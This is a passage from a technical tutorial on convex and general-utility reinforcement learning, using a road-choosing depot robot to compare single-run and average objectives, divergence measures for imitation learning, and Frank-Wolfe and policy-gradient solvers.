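where the variance is that of a single run's shares. So the gap is large when runs differ a lot from one another. For squared distance $c = 2$ and the bound is exact, which gives 0.042 for the robot that tosses daily.

They also correct a suggestion by Mutti and colleagues that the difference disappears when runs never end. With discounting, the early days get most of the weight, so luck on those days never averages out. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot that tosses daily has a gap of 0.022 even in an endless run. With long-run averages, its share of A settles at 70% in practically every run and the gap disappears. For the robot that keeps its first toss, the gap is 0.42 in both cases.

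### Turning single-run scores into a reward

The finite-trials objective may look as hard to express as a reward as the infinite-trials one, but memory makes it possible. The construction in Mutti and colleagues works as follows:

1. Replace each state by the whole history that led to it. The actions stay the same, and each action appends its result to the history.
2. Pay nothing until the run ends.
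3. At the end, pay $F(\hat d_h)$, where $\hat d_h$ are the shares in the history $h$ that has just finished.

The expected return is then

$$\sum_h \Pr(h)\, F(\hat d_h) = \mathbb{E}[F(\hat d)].$$

This is an ordinary additive objective in a larger MDP. For the depot, the designer gives a reward of $-2(x-0.7)^2$ on the tenth evening, and the robot maximises its reward by using A on exactly seven days.

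Even a reward that depends on the history cannot represent the infinite-trials objective. Under any such reward, the expected reward of a robot that keeps its first toss is a weighted average of the expected rewards for always using road A and always using road B, so it cannot exceed both. Yet the infinite-trials objective ranks this robot above both, with a squared distance of 0 against 0.18 for always A and 0.98 for always B. The objective depends on how often each history occurs across runs, which a robot cannot learn by remembering more of its own run.

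Memory doesn't help the robot score better on the infinite-trials objective either. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, show this for the discounted, long-run and fixed-length settings. Given any policy with memory, they construct one that uses only the current state and step. In state $s$ at step $t$, it picks action $a$ with the same probability as the original policy does, averaged over the original policy's runs that are in $s$ at step $t$. By induction over steps, both policies then visit each state with the same probability at every step.

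### What the memory costs

An agent rarely needs its whole history. If the goal depends only on the highest motor temperature in a run, the agent can store one extra number, the maximum so far, and update it after each step. If the goal depends on the share of visits each state receives, the agent needs its current state and a count of visits to each state. The order of earlier visits doesn't matter, because the final score depends only on the counts and what can happen next depends only on the current state.

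The table gives the number of values that this memory may take by the end of a run, assuming one temperature reading per state.

| What the agent remembers | 2 states, 10 steps | 100 states, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Running maximum | 2 | 100 |
| Visit counts | 11 | About $4.5 \times 10^{58}$ |
| Full sequence of states | 1,024 | $10^{200}$ |

For $S$ states and $T$ steps, there are $S^T$ possible sequences. Recording only how often each state occurs reduces this to $\binom{T+S-1}{S-1}$ possible sets of counts, which is far fewer but still too many to list for 100 states.

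Discounting removes even this reduction in the number of cases. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, replace the history with the current state and a running discounted total for each state-action pair. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a day on A followed by a day on B gives totals of 1 and 0.9, while the reverse order gives 0.9 and 1. Different histories therefore give different totals, so there are as many cases as there are histories. The totals are still convenient because their number is fixed and they are easy to update.

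### When a policy needs to remember

Any MDP with a fixed reward has an optimal deterministic policy, including the larger MDP built from histories. So for a single run, some deterministic policy that depends on the history is optimal, and the randomness that infinite-trials goals often require is unnecessary.

A policy can sometimes follow a fixed schedule instead of remembering its history. In the basic depot, "A for the first seven days, then B" works as well as counting. In general, if the environment has no randomness and always starts in the same state, a deterministic policy produces the same sequence of actions every time, so a fixed schedule can copy it.

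Memory becomes valuable when the environment is unpredictable. Suppose that road A is closed on a random 20% of mornings and the robot must then use B. The best policy counts the days spent on A and takes A whenever it is open until the count reaches seven. It spends exactly seven days on A in 88% of runs, and its average squared distance is 0.005. The best policy that uses only the date and whether A is open tries A on nine fixed days. It spends exactly seven days on A in 30% of runs, and its average squared distance is 0.030.

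Mutti and colleagues claim that a policy without memory must randomise whenever the best policy with memory would react to the past. This is not true of policies that know the date, since the nine-day plan in the closed-road example involves no randomness. A run reaches each combination of state and date at most once, so the expected score is linear in the action probabilities chosen there, and some choice without randomness is always among the best. A policy that must use the same probabilities at every visit may have to randomise, as the depot robot does when it has neither a calendar nor a memory.

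Three small experiments in *Challenging Common Assumptions* compare the best policy for one run with the best policy for the average. Mutti and colleagues computed both policies exactly, then ran each 1,000 times:

- **Even coverage.** The goal was to maximise the entropy of visits to three states in 6 steps. The single-run policy visited the states evenly every time. The infinite-trials policy randomised in all three states, and some of its runs were uneven.
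- **Caution.** In 5 steps, an investor chose between a safe state with a low reward and a risky one with a high reward, from which chance could lead to a state that paid nothing. The score was the average result in the worst 40% of cases. The single-run policy reacted to its luck so far and did significantly better.
- **Imitation.** The goal was to match an expert who spent one third of the time in one state and two thirds in another, as measured by KL divergence over 12 steps. The single-run policy matched the expert exactly in every run, and the infinite-trials policy missed in some.

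These environments are deliberately as simple as possible, so the results show that the gap exists but provide little evidence about its size in practical tasks.

*The Importance of Non-Markovianity* adds two tests of entropy. The first represents an agent placed between two rooms with just enough time to visit both. A person would explore one room and then the other. A policy that tosses a fair coin each time it returns to the middle visits the same room twice in half of its runs. Over 9 steps in a three-state version of this problem, the policy with memory always found an ideal path, while the best stationary policy often did not. Some of this advantage arises because a stationary policy cannot take the time step into account. The second test, River Swim, makes one of three states hard to reach. Over 10 steps, both policies reached it about equally well, but only the one with memory then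 visited the other two evenly.

### Several runs at once

An owner who pools several runs must also ask what the agent knows about the other runs. Mutti and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the first, the runs follow one another and the agent keeps its memory, so $n$ runs of $T$ steps amount to one run of $nT$ steps. In the second, the runs happen in parallel and a central policy sees them all, so they amount to one run of a larger system whose state combines the states of all the copies. Deterministic policies are enough in these two cases.

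Copies of a policy that run in parallel without communicating may need randomness. Suppose two robots with identical software each make one trip, and the owner wants them to use different roads. Any deterministic policy sends both down the same road, so the pooled entropy is zero. If each robot picks between two roads by tossing a fair coin, they split up half the time and the expected pooled entropy is 0.35. With communication, they could always split up and reach 0.69.

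### Why the exact problem is hard, and what to do instead

Mutti and colleagues argue that finding the best policy for a single run is NP-hard. Their proof in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity* starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part conditions. It goes on in three steps:

1. Encode 3SAT as the question of whether any policy earns more than zero in a partially observable MDP, where the agent sees only part of the state.
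2. Note that finding the best policy there is at least as hard as answering that question.
3. Take the hidden state to be the full history and let the agent see only its last entry. Then convert a solution of the single-run problem into a solution of the partially observable one.

The conversion in the third step averages the best policy's actions over all histories that end in the same state on the same date. This does not always give the best memoryless policy. For the closed road, averaging the counting policy gives a squared distance of 0.036, worse than the nine-day plan's 0.030, so this step seems to need repair.

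The conclusion does not depend on it, because Santos and colleagues give a shorter proof. They start from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to exactly $k$. The agent meets the numbers one at a time and decides whether to include each one. The score is the squared difference between its total and $k$, so some policy scores zero exactly when the answer is yes. This function is smooth and convex, so a well-behaved $F$ does not make the problem easy in general. They prove this for discounted runs, and the same construction works without discounting.

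Individual problems may still be manageable. Subset sum itself is easy if the numbers are small, because remembering the running total is enough. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity* suggests several less demanding kinds of memory: the last few states, a record of visits that fades with time, or a recurrent neural network that learns what to keep. Remembering two states is enough in the three-state test, but in River Swim any window shorter than the run causes some loss.

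It also suggests tree search, which chooses an action by simulating possible futures from the present position and so avoids planning for histories that never occur. Santos and colleagues implemented this in 2025. Their method stops each run after $H$ steps, which adds an error of at most $8L\gamma^H$, or about $0.0002L$ when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 100$. At every step it simulates 4,000 continuations and picks the action that looks best given the running totals.

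They tested tree search on nine combinations of task and environment, with ten runs each. The tasks were even coverage, imitation and protection against the worst of several cost functions. Tree search scored better on average than the infinite-trials optimum in eight of the nine combinations and about the same in the ninth, which was imitation in a simulated taxi. On a slippery grid called FrozenLake, the imitation error fell from 0.05 to 0.02. These environments are small and discrete, and the method needs a simulator or a good model of the environment.

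### Choosing between the objectives

The owner can decide by imagining that every run is one-sided but the average is exactly right. If that would be a failure, the goal concerns single runs and the finite-trials objective is right. If the consequences add up over a known number of runs, such as a fleet's combined wear on two roads in a month, the owner should pool those runs before applying $F$. The infinite-trials objective is right when the number of runs is very large, or when the probabilities themselves matter, as when the owner wants to stop thieves from predicting the route.

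Since the infinite-trials problem is much easier to solve, it can also serve as an approximation when single runs matter. The designer should then simulate runs of the resulting policy, score each run separately, and compare the average with the infinite-trials score. If the two scores are close, the policy is good enough, because by Jensen's inequality no policy can beat the infinite-trials optimum on either objective. If they are far apart, the designer should next try the smallest memory that determines $F$, and then tree search.

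## Choosing how to measure mismatch and coverage

So far the depot owner has mostly measured mismatch by the squared distance between two pairs of route shares. In a larger problem the designer must choose what the shares describe (places, actions or whole runs) and which formula turns the differences into one number. Every measure below is zero when the policy matches the target exactly, but when no policy can do so, the formula determines which one counts as best.

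### What to compare

Suppose a robot drives round a ring road with three stops, moving one stop a day. In the long run, a clockwise robot and an anticlockwise one both spend a third of their days at each stop, so their state distributions are identical even though they never make the same journey. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar circle to show the limits of matching states. The problem is worse in the one-state depot, where every policy has the same state distribution.

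Comparing state-action pairs removes this ambiguity for stationary policies. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that if two such policies have equal shares, they have equal action probabilities in every visited state. Policies with memory can still differ despite equal shares, like the depot robot that tosses its coin once and the one that tosses it daily. Over ten days, the KL divergence between their distributions over whole trajectories is 5.5 if the one-toss robot's distribution is the first argument, but infinite if the daily tosser's is, because the daily tosser produces mixed runs that the one-toss robot never does.

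Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, prove that for a broad family of measures, including KL, the divergence between two policies' average state-action distributions never exceeds the divergence between their trajectory distributions. They still compare state-action distributions, because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the length of a run.

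Videos of an expert show how states change but not which actions caused the changes, so a designer may have to compare transitions from $s$ to $s'$. Write $d$ for the policy's distribution and $q$ for the target's. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, give the exact cost of leaving out the actions:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(d(s,a)\,\|\,q(s,a)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(d(s,s')\,\|\,q(s,s')\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(d(a \mid s,s')\,\|\,q(a \mid s,s')\big).$$

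The last term is zero if only one action can cause each transition, as on the ring road. In the basic depot, both routes start and end at the depot, so the last term contains the entire mismatch. For robots, the size of the term depends on the machine. *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* (2020) argues that it almost vanishes in deterministic robot tasks, because in typical simulated robots each feasible transition has exactly one action. But Yang and colleagues point to robotic hands with redundant joints, where countless combinations of forces produce the same change of pose.

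Matching states alone is enough if nothing the designer values depends on the actions. This is true when the goal is to cover states evenly. It is also true when the reward depends only on the state, because policies with equal state shares then earn equal returns. Matching states is also enough if only one policy can produce the target's state shares, as in the depot where route B takes two days. Designers also match states when the expert and the learner have different bodies, but a good match then doesn't guarantee similar behaviour.

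*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) tests how much the choice matters on four simulated locomotion tasks. It compares plain copying, which fits the expert's actions only in states the expert visited, with two forms of adversarial imitation that match state-action distributions using opposite directions of KL. With four demonstrations on the Ant task, copying scored 82 and the other two scored 6,024 and 6,607. Both beat copying in every setting, so the direction of KL cannot explain the advantage. The experimenters kept only one step in twenty from each demonstration, which put copying at a disadvantage. The results are also weak evidence about the effect of direction when an expert has several distinct ways of succeeding, which Ghasemipour and colleagues left for later work.

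### Five measures

In the table, $m$ is the average of $d$ and $q$. A density is the counterpart of a share when states vary continuously.

| Measure | Formula | What it needs | Cost of visiting a state the target never visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | $\sum (d-q)^2$ | Both sets of shares | $d^2$ |
| KL from policy to target | $\sum d \ln(d/q)$ | Samples from the policy and the ratio of densities | Infinite |
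| KL from target to policy | $\sum q \ln(q/d)$ | Samples from the target and the policy's density | No direct cost |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(d \,\Vert\, m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, m)$ | Samples from both and a classifier | $\tfrac12 d \ln 2$ |
| Wasserstein | Least average distance needed to move $d$ onto $q$ | Samples from both and a distance between states | Grows with the distance to states the target visits |

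Many papers call KL(policy ‖ target) the "reverse" divergence and KL(target ‖ policy) the "forward" one. A state with positive probability only under the target adds nothing to the reverse divergence but makes the forward one infinite, and the opposite is true of a state with positive probability only under the policy.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) uses squared distance in place of forward KL because squared distance never becomes infinite. According to the paper, the two behave alike when the state distribution $d$ is close to the target $q$. More exactly, KL is then close to $\tfrac12 \sum (d-q)^2/q$, which divides each squared error by the target's share. Plain squared distance omits this division, so it gives much less weight to rare states. Missing a state with a target share of 0.002 adds only 0.000004 to the squared distance.

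The Wasserstein distance is the only measure in the table that accounts for how far apart states are. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) explains it as moving piles of earth into holes with as little carrying as possible. Suppose the target is always at one stop, one policy is always 1 km away from it, and another is always 10 km away. Their Wasserstein distances from the target are 1 and 10. Both policies have a squared distance of 2, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of $\ln 2$ and infinite KL in both directions, so those measures don't show which is nearer.

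The best pairing of piles and holes depends on the whole run, so Dadashi and colleagues also use a greedy pairing, which matches each visit as it happens and gives an upper bound on the true cost. In their three-step illustration, the greedy cost is 7 and the true cost is 5.

Densities are often the hardest thing to obtain. Freund, Sarafian and Kraus (2023), in *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning*, trained separate density models for the expert and the agent and used their log ratio as a reward. This failed on all their benchmarks, partly because each model was unreliable on the other's data. A classifier avoids the separate densities. If it sees equally many samples from both sources, its ideal output for a state-action pair, as Burnwal and colleagues show, is

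$$c = \frac{q}{q+d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln\frac{q}{d} = \ln c - \ln(1-c).$$

A real classifier only approximates this. Ke and colleagues estimate divergences with a formula that never exceeds the true value if its averages are exact. In their small tests, the estimates for forward KL and Jensen–Shannon were often far too low for the policies that scored best, so a small estimated divergence is weak evidence of a match.

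### When the target is out of reach

Suppose a robot has three routes and the target shares are (0.499, 0.002, 0.499). The middle route is rarely suitable, but the other two are equally good. The robot's software can only be set to always take the same good route or to take all three routes equally often.

For the single route, KL from policy to target is $\ln(1/0.499) \approx 0.70$. For the even spread it is

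$$\tfrac13\Big[2\ln\frac{1/3}{0.499} + \ln\frac{1/3}{0.002}\Big] \approx 1.44,$$

mostly because a third of the trips use the middle route. KL from target to policy is infinite for the single route, which leaves out routes that the target uses. For the even spread it is $0.998\ln(1.497) + 0.002\ln(0.006) \approx 0.39$.

| Measure | One good route always | All three equally | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
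| KL from policy to target | 0.70 | 1.44 | Single route |
| KL from target to policy | Infinite | 0.39 | Even spread |
| Squared distance | 0.50 | 0.16 | Even spread |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.22 | 0.13 | Even spread |
| Wasserstein, all routes 1 apart | 0.50 | 0.33 | Even spread |

This is the usual illustration of why people call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering, or mode-covering. But the two directions favour different settings here only because neither setting can reach the target. If the robot could choose any three probabilities, minimising either divergence would give the target.

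GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, demonstrate this with a target that has several peaks. When they fitted a single bell curve, reverse KL settled on one peak and forward KL spread across them. When they fitted a flexible distribution, both directions reproduced the target well. (KL penalties in language models raise a further issue, because the penalty also helps to define the target.)

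The behaviour selected by minimising reverse KL depends on which settings the robot has. Suppose we add a setting that splits trips evenly between the two good routes. Its reverse KL is only 0.002, so minimising this "mode-seeking" measure now selects two modes. Forward KL is still infinite for this setting, because it never uses a route that the target uses on 0.2% of trips.

By Pinsker's inequality, no outcome's share can differ from the target by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. *TMPO* (2026) presents this as a guarantee of diversity for forward KL, but it also holds for reverse KL. For a fair coin against the 70:30 target, the actual error is 0.20, and the limit is 0.21 using the reverse divergence of 0.087 and 0.20 using the forward divergence of 0.082. A policy that misses a large mode must therefore have a substantial divergence in both directions.

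In practice, often no policy can match the target exactly. Ghasemipour and colleagues, for example, drew some targets by hand as lines and points in space for a robot arm to follow, and there may be no policy that matches such a drawing. The designer then has to decide whether it is worse to miss part of the target or to visit states outside it. Ke and colleagues favour reverse KL for a driver who may pass a tree on the left or the right, because a policy that averages the two hits the tree. In a bandit problem, where an agent makes a single choice, their expert chose actions $a$ and $b$ equally often. The learner could always take $a$, always take $b$, or use a noisy policy that sometimes took a third action. Reverse KL selected a policy that always took one of the expert's actions, while forward KL and Jensen–Shannon selected the noisy policy. The argument for reverse KL assumes that one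 good route is enough. A designer who wants both routes used has more reason to choose forward KL, provided that some visits to bad states are tolerable.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that when the target excludes some outcomes completely, reverse KL is infinite for every policy that gives all outcomes some probability. Softening the target, by giving the excluded outcomes a small probability, makes the divergence finite but can favour narrow policies. In Dymetman's example, the ideal shares of five outcomes are (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). One candidate policy keeps these proportions but puts 7% on the two excluded outcomes. Another puts only 2% on them but 88% on the third outcome. The first is much closer to the ideal overall, but the second has the lower reverse KL once the softened target gives the excluded outcomes less than about one chance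 in six million.

Some measures lie between these extremes. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes the $\alpha$-divergences, a family with a parameter that balances coverage against precision. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) gives a different family that ranges from forward KL to a measure of the worst-covered state-action pair. Freund and colleagues doubt that anyone can say in advance which divergence is best, and think the choice matters less than the method of minimising it.

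### Features decide what counts as different

All these measures depend on how the designer describes a state. Suppose the designer of the three-route robot records only "good road" or "middle road". The target shares become (0.998, 0.002). For a robot that always takes the same good road, reverse KL falls from 0.70 to 0.002 without any change in behaviour, because the description no longer distinguishes the two good roads. A lemma in Ke and colleagues implies that merging states cannot raise a KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence.

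Too much detail causes the opposite problem. If each state includes the exact date, no state recurs and even a perfect imitator appears to match nothing. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest matching selected features, such as a walking robot's position on the ground. This makes sense if only the path matters, but it treats walking and crawling along the same path as identical.

For the Wasserstein distance, the designer also has to choose how far apart states are. If the middle route is 10 away from each of the two good ones, which remain 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance is 0.52 for the single route and 3.3 for the even spread, which reverses the ranking in the table. Dadashi and colleagues divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the demonstrations so that the units made no difference. For a door-opening task with camera images, they learned the distance between states from the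 demonstrations.

A poor measure can improve while the behaviour stays wrong. Burnwal and colleagues describe a loss based on the distance from each of the learner's states to the nearest expert state. A learner can make this loss zero by staying in one demonstrated state forever. Adding the distance from each expert state to the nearest learner state fixes this. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Schroecker and Isbell, 2020) also distinguishes staying near the demonstrations from visiting all of them equally often. Its method needs a model of the agent's own visits to achieve the second. Burnwal and colleagues also describe a robot that should put a pen in a box. If most of the reward comes from resembling the end of the demonstration, the robot can move to the box without the pen.

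### Checking the result

One check is to score the policy with a measure that wasn't used to train it. Dadashi and colleagues did this for an adversarial method by computing its Wasserstein distance from the expert at the end of each run. The distance fell during training, which is good evidence that the method was approaching the expert. Their own method had a lower distance in four of six tasks, but this is less surprising because that method was trained on an upper bound of the same distance.

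Testing a learned measure on saved policies is less reliable. Freund and colleagues saved successive versions of a copying policy and compared each version's true reward with its score from a learned measure. Many measures ranked the versions perfectly but still failed completely when an agent trained on them. A ranking with no upward trend was more informative, because it usually meant training would fail.

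The designer should also count visits to each mode, both within single runs and over all runs together, and collect enough data to interpret the counts. A robot that takes A with probability 0.7 will usually take it on about 61 to 79 of 100 days, so 65 days on A is consistent with that probability. Detecting that a policy never uses a route with a target share of 0.002 takes about 1,500 trips. With fewer, even a policy that matches the target exactly has more than a 5% chance of never taking that route.

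Finally, the designer can train a new classifier to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the target's, then test it on held-out samples. The classifier used in training is unreliable for this test because the policy has adapted to it and, as Burnwal and colleagues note, designers rarely train it to its optimum. With equal numbers of samples from the policy and the target, the best possible accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\sum|d-q|$. This is 60% for a fair coin against the 70:30 target, where 50% would mean no detected difference. For the policy that omits only the rare middle route, it is 50.1%, so the classifier would almost certainly miss the omission and the owner would need the visit counts to find it. A classifier can distinguish the one-toss robot from the daily tosser only if it sees whole runs rather than single days.

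## Solving the problem with a changing reward

Once the owner has chosen a measure, such as squared distance from the 70:30 split, the robot still has to learn the behaviour. Standard training algorithms need a reward, and no fixed reward makes the 70:30 split the only best behaviour, but the designer can reach it by changing the reward over several rounds. In each round, the designer sets a higher reward for whatever the robot has done too little of so far, trains a policy on that reward and recounts the visits. Each round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the robot's average behaviour over the rounds approaches the 70:30 split.

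### The Frank-Wolfe method

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published the standard version of this idea in 1956, for quadratic programming. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, applied it to the states an agent visits. Suppose we want to minimise a smooth convex function $f$ of the occupancy measure, and the policies trained so far have the average measure $\bar d$. Because $f$ is convex, its graph never falls below the tangent plane at $\bar d$:

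$$f(d) \ \ge\ f(\bar d) + \nabla f(\bar d)\cdot(d - \bar d).$$

The right side is linear in $d$, so minimising it is the same as maximising expected return with the reward $-\nabla f(\bar d)$. This gives the following method:

1. Train or pick any policy, and let $\bar d_1$ be its occupancy measure.
2. Set the reward of each state-action pair to $r_k(s,a) = -\partial f/\partial d(s,a)$, evaluated at $\bar d_k$.
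3. Train a policy that maximises this reward, and let $d_{k+1}$ be its occupancy measure.
4. Update the average to $\bar d_{k+1} = (1-\eta_k)\,\bar d_k + \eta_k\, d_{k+1}$.
5. Repeat from step 2, then return the mixture policy that draws each trained policy with its weight in the average.

With $\eta_k = 1/(k+1)$, all the policies have equal weight. Hazan and colleagues use a constant $\eta$, which gives recent policies more weight.

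In the depot, let $x$ be the share of A in the mixture so far. The squared distance is $(x-0.7)^2 + (1-x-0.3)^2$, so the reward is $2(0.7-x)$ for a day on A and $2(x-0.7)$ for a day on B. If the first policy always takes A, the rounds go as follows:

| Policies so far | Share of A in the mixture | Reward for A minus reward for B | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.2 | Always B |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Always A |
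| 3 | 0.667 | 0.133 | Always A |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.2 | Always B |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Always A |
| 6 | 0.667 | 0.133 | Always A |
| 7 | 0.714 | −0.057 | Always B |

After ten policies the share is exactly 0.7, and after $k$ policies it is within $0.7/k$ of the target. But every policy in the last column is all A or all B, because the reward is fixed within each round. The solution is therefore the mixture, since an owner who keeps only the last policy gets a robot that always takes the same road, however long the training lasts.

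The general proof of convergence is short. Let $h_k = f(\bar d_k) - f(d^\star)$ be the remaining error, where $d^\star$ is the best achievable measure. Let $C$ limit the curvature of $f$, so that a step of size $\eta$ raises $f$ above its tangent plane by at most $C\eta^2/2$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
f(\bar d_{k+1}) &\le f(\bar d_k) + \eta\,\nabla f(\bar d_k)\cdot(d_{k+1} - \bar d_k) + \tfrac{C}{2}\eta^2 \\
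&\le f(\bar d_k) + \eta\,\nabla f(\bar d_k)\cdot(d^\star - \bar d_k) + \tfrac{C}{2}\eta^2 \\
&\le f(\bar d_k) - \eta\, h_k + \tfrac{C}{2}\eta^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line holds because $d_{k+1}$ is the best measure for the current reward, so $d^\star$ cannot do better. The third line uses the tangent plane again. Hence $h_{k+1} \le (1-\eta)h_k + C\eta^2/2$. With equal weights, adding up these inequalities gives

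$$h_K \ \le\ \frac{h_1 + \tfrac{C}{2}\ln K}{K}.$$

The same argument gives a stopping rule. The remaining error cannot exceed the extra reward the newly trained policy earns over the mixture, $r_k\cdot d_{k+1} - r_k\cdot \bar d_k$. When the depot mixture has a share of 0.75, "always B" earns 0.1 and the mixture earns −0.05, so the error is at most 0.15. This bound is loose here, since the true error is 0.005, but the designer can compute it without knowing the optimum. The bound is valid only if step 3 finds the best policy.

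Choosing the weights better can save many rounds. Zahavy and colleagues describe a "fully corrective" variant that chooses the best weights for all the policies found so far after each new policy is added. In the depot it needs only two policies, because once it has "always A" and "always B" it can weight them 0.7 and 0.3. For strongly convex functions (those that curve upwards at some minimum rate in every direction), the variant's error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round.

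### Turning the mixture into one policy

A mixture is awkward to use. Someone has to store every policy, and a robot that draws one of the depot policies follows one road for the whole run. When $f$ applies to the average over many runs, a single randomised policy with the same occupancy measure can replace the mixture. If policy $i$ has weight $\alpha_i$ and occupancy measure $d_i$, the formula for recovering a policy from an occupancy measure gives

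$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\, d_i(s,a)}{\sum_i \alpha_i \sum_{a'} d_i(s,a')}.$$

In the basic depot, this is a 70:30 coin toss every morning.

Averaging the action probabilities directly usually gives the wrong answer. In the depot example where route B takes two days, mixing "always A" and "always B" with weights 0.7 and 0.3 puts the robot on A for 70% of days. The formula weights each policy by how often it visits the state, so the robot chooses A on about 82% of departures and still spends 70% of days on A. If we average the action probabilities instead, the robot chooses A on 70% of departures and spends only 54% of days on it.

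With neural networks, the designer cannot list $d_i(s,a)$ for every state, but can run the mixture many times, record the states and actions with the right discounting, and train one network to predict the action from the state. This network would be exactly the policy in the formula if it fit unlimited data perfectly. With limited data, its errors can lead the agent into states that the mixture rarely visited.

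### A game between rewards and policies

Frank-Wolfe belongs to a larger family of methods, which Zahavy and colleagues derive by treating training as a game between two algorithms. One algorithm sets costs (negative rewards), and the other chooses a policy.

The derivation starts from the Fenchel conjugate of $f$,

$$f^*(\lambda) = \max_d\, \big(\lambda\cdot d - f(d)\big).$$

The vector $\lambda$ has one entry for each state-action pair. Geometrically, $\lambda\cdot d - f^*(\lambda)$ is the highest plane with slope $\lambda$ that never rises above $f$. A convex function without jumps is the upper envelope of all such planes, so

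$$f(d) = \max_\lambda\, \big(\lambda\cdot d - f^*(\lambda)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \min_d f(d) = \min_d \max_\lambda\, \big(\lambda\cdot d - f^*(\lambda)\big).$$

We write $\mathcal L(d,\lambda)$ for the expression in brackets. For a fixed $\lambda$, the policy player minimises $\lambda\cdot d$, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward $-\lambda$. The cost player chooses $\lambda$ to maximise $\mathcal L$.

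In the depot, only the extra cost of a day on A relative to B matters, so $\lambda$ can be a single number. The squared distance is $2(p-0.7)^2$, its conjugate is $0.7\lambda + \lambda^2/8$, and

$$\mathcal L(p,\lambda) = \lambda(p - 0.7) - \frac{\lambda^2}{8}.$$

If $p = 0.8$, the cost player's best choice is $\lambda = 0.4$, which gives 0.02, the squared distance at 0.8. At the solution $p = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 0$. The two roads then cost the same, so every policy is a best reply to the final cost. Knowing the solution's $\lambda$ is therefore no help in finding $p$, and the algorithm has to keep track of the policies along the way:

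```
for k = 1, ..., K:
    λ_k = cost player's choice, given d_1, ..., d_(k-1)
    d_k = occupancy measure of the policy player, trained on reward -λ_k
return the average of d_1, ..., d_K
```

Zahavy and colleagues call this a meta-algorithm because any suitable algorithm can fill either role. The requirement is low regret. A player's average regret is how much worse it did per round than the best single choice in hindsight. Write $R_\pi$ and $R_\lambda$ for the two average regrets. Then

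$$
\begin{aligned}
f(\bar d) &= \max_\lambda \frac1K\sum_k \mathcal L(d_k,\lambda) \\
&= \frac1K\sum_k \mathcal L(d_k,\lambda_k) + R_\lambda \\
&= \min_d \frac1K\sum_k \mathcal L(d,\lambda_k) + R_\pi + R_\lambda \\
&\le \min_d f(d) + R_\pi + R_\lambda.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because $\mathcal L$ is linear in $d$, the next two apply the definitions of regret, and the last holds because $\mathcal L(d,\lambda) \le f(d)$. The paper writes the players' loss functions with their arguments swapped. Many standard algorithms have average regret of order $1/\sqrt K$, which gives an error of the same order. Dividing this error bound by ten takes a hundred times as many rounds.

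A simple strategy for the cost player is "follow the leader", which picks the $\lambda$ that would have done best against the average of the past policies. This $\lambda$ is $\nabla f(\bar d_{k-1})$. If the policy player replies with the best policy for the current reward, the game becomes the Frank-Wolfe method, whose first rounds are shown in the depot table above. The policy player then has no regret because it sees the cost before it moves. Apprenticeship learning, in which an agent imitates an expert, is another special case of the game.

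Finding the best policy in every round takes a lot of computation. Zahavy and colleagues show that the policy player can instead make one update per round. They prove this by adapting UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities and plans with the most favourable ones. UCRL2 was designed for a fixed unknown reward, but its regret bound still holds when the reward changes from round to round, provided the algorithm receives the new reward before it plans. They conjecture that other reinforcement learning algorithms can be adapted in the same way.

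The same game can handle constraints by adding penalties for breaking them. To demonstrate this, Zahavy and colleagues trained Impala, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, on Deep Sea, a small grid where only one exact sequence of actions leads to a reward. They required the entropy of the agent's state visits to be at least half the maximum. Plain Impala did poorly, while the constrained version did about as well as a method built for hard exploration. They call the experiments a proof of concept, run on simple grid worlds without tuning.

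### Policy gradients

Another approach keeps a single policy and improves it in small steps. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta f(d_\theta) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\partial f}{\partial d(s,a)}\, \nabla_\theta\, d_\theta(s,a).$$

The formula for an ordinary return is the same, up to a constant, but with the fixed reward $r(s,a)$ in place of the partial derivative. So a designer can compute $-\partial f/\partial d(s,a)$ at the current policy, take one step of any standard policy gradient method with it as the fixed reward, and then recompute it.

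For the depot, suppose the robot adjusts $p$ directly with a step size of 0.1. The reward difference between the roads is $4(0.7-p)$, so each step adds $0.4(0.7-p)$ to $p$. Starting from 1, $p$ moves to 0.88, 0.81, 0.76 and 0.74, and its distance from 0.7 shrinks by 40% each time. The last policy is the answer, so there is no mixture to store, unlike with Frank-Wolfe.

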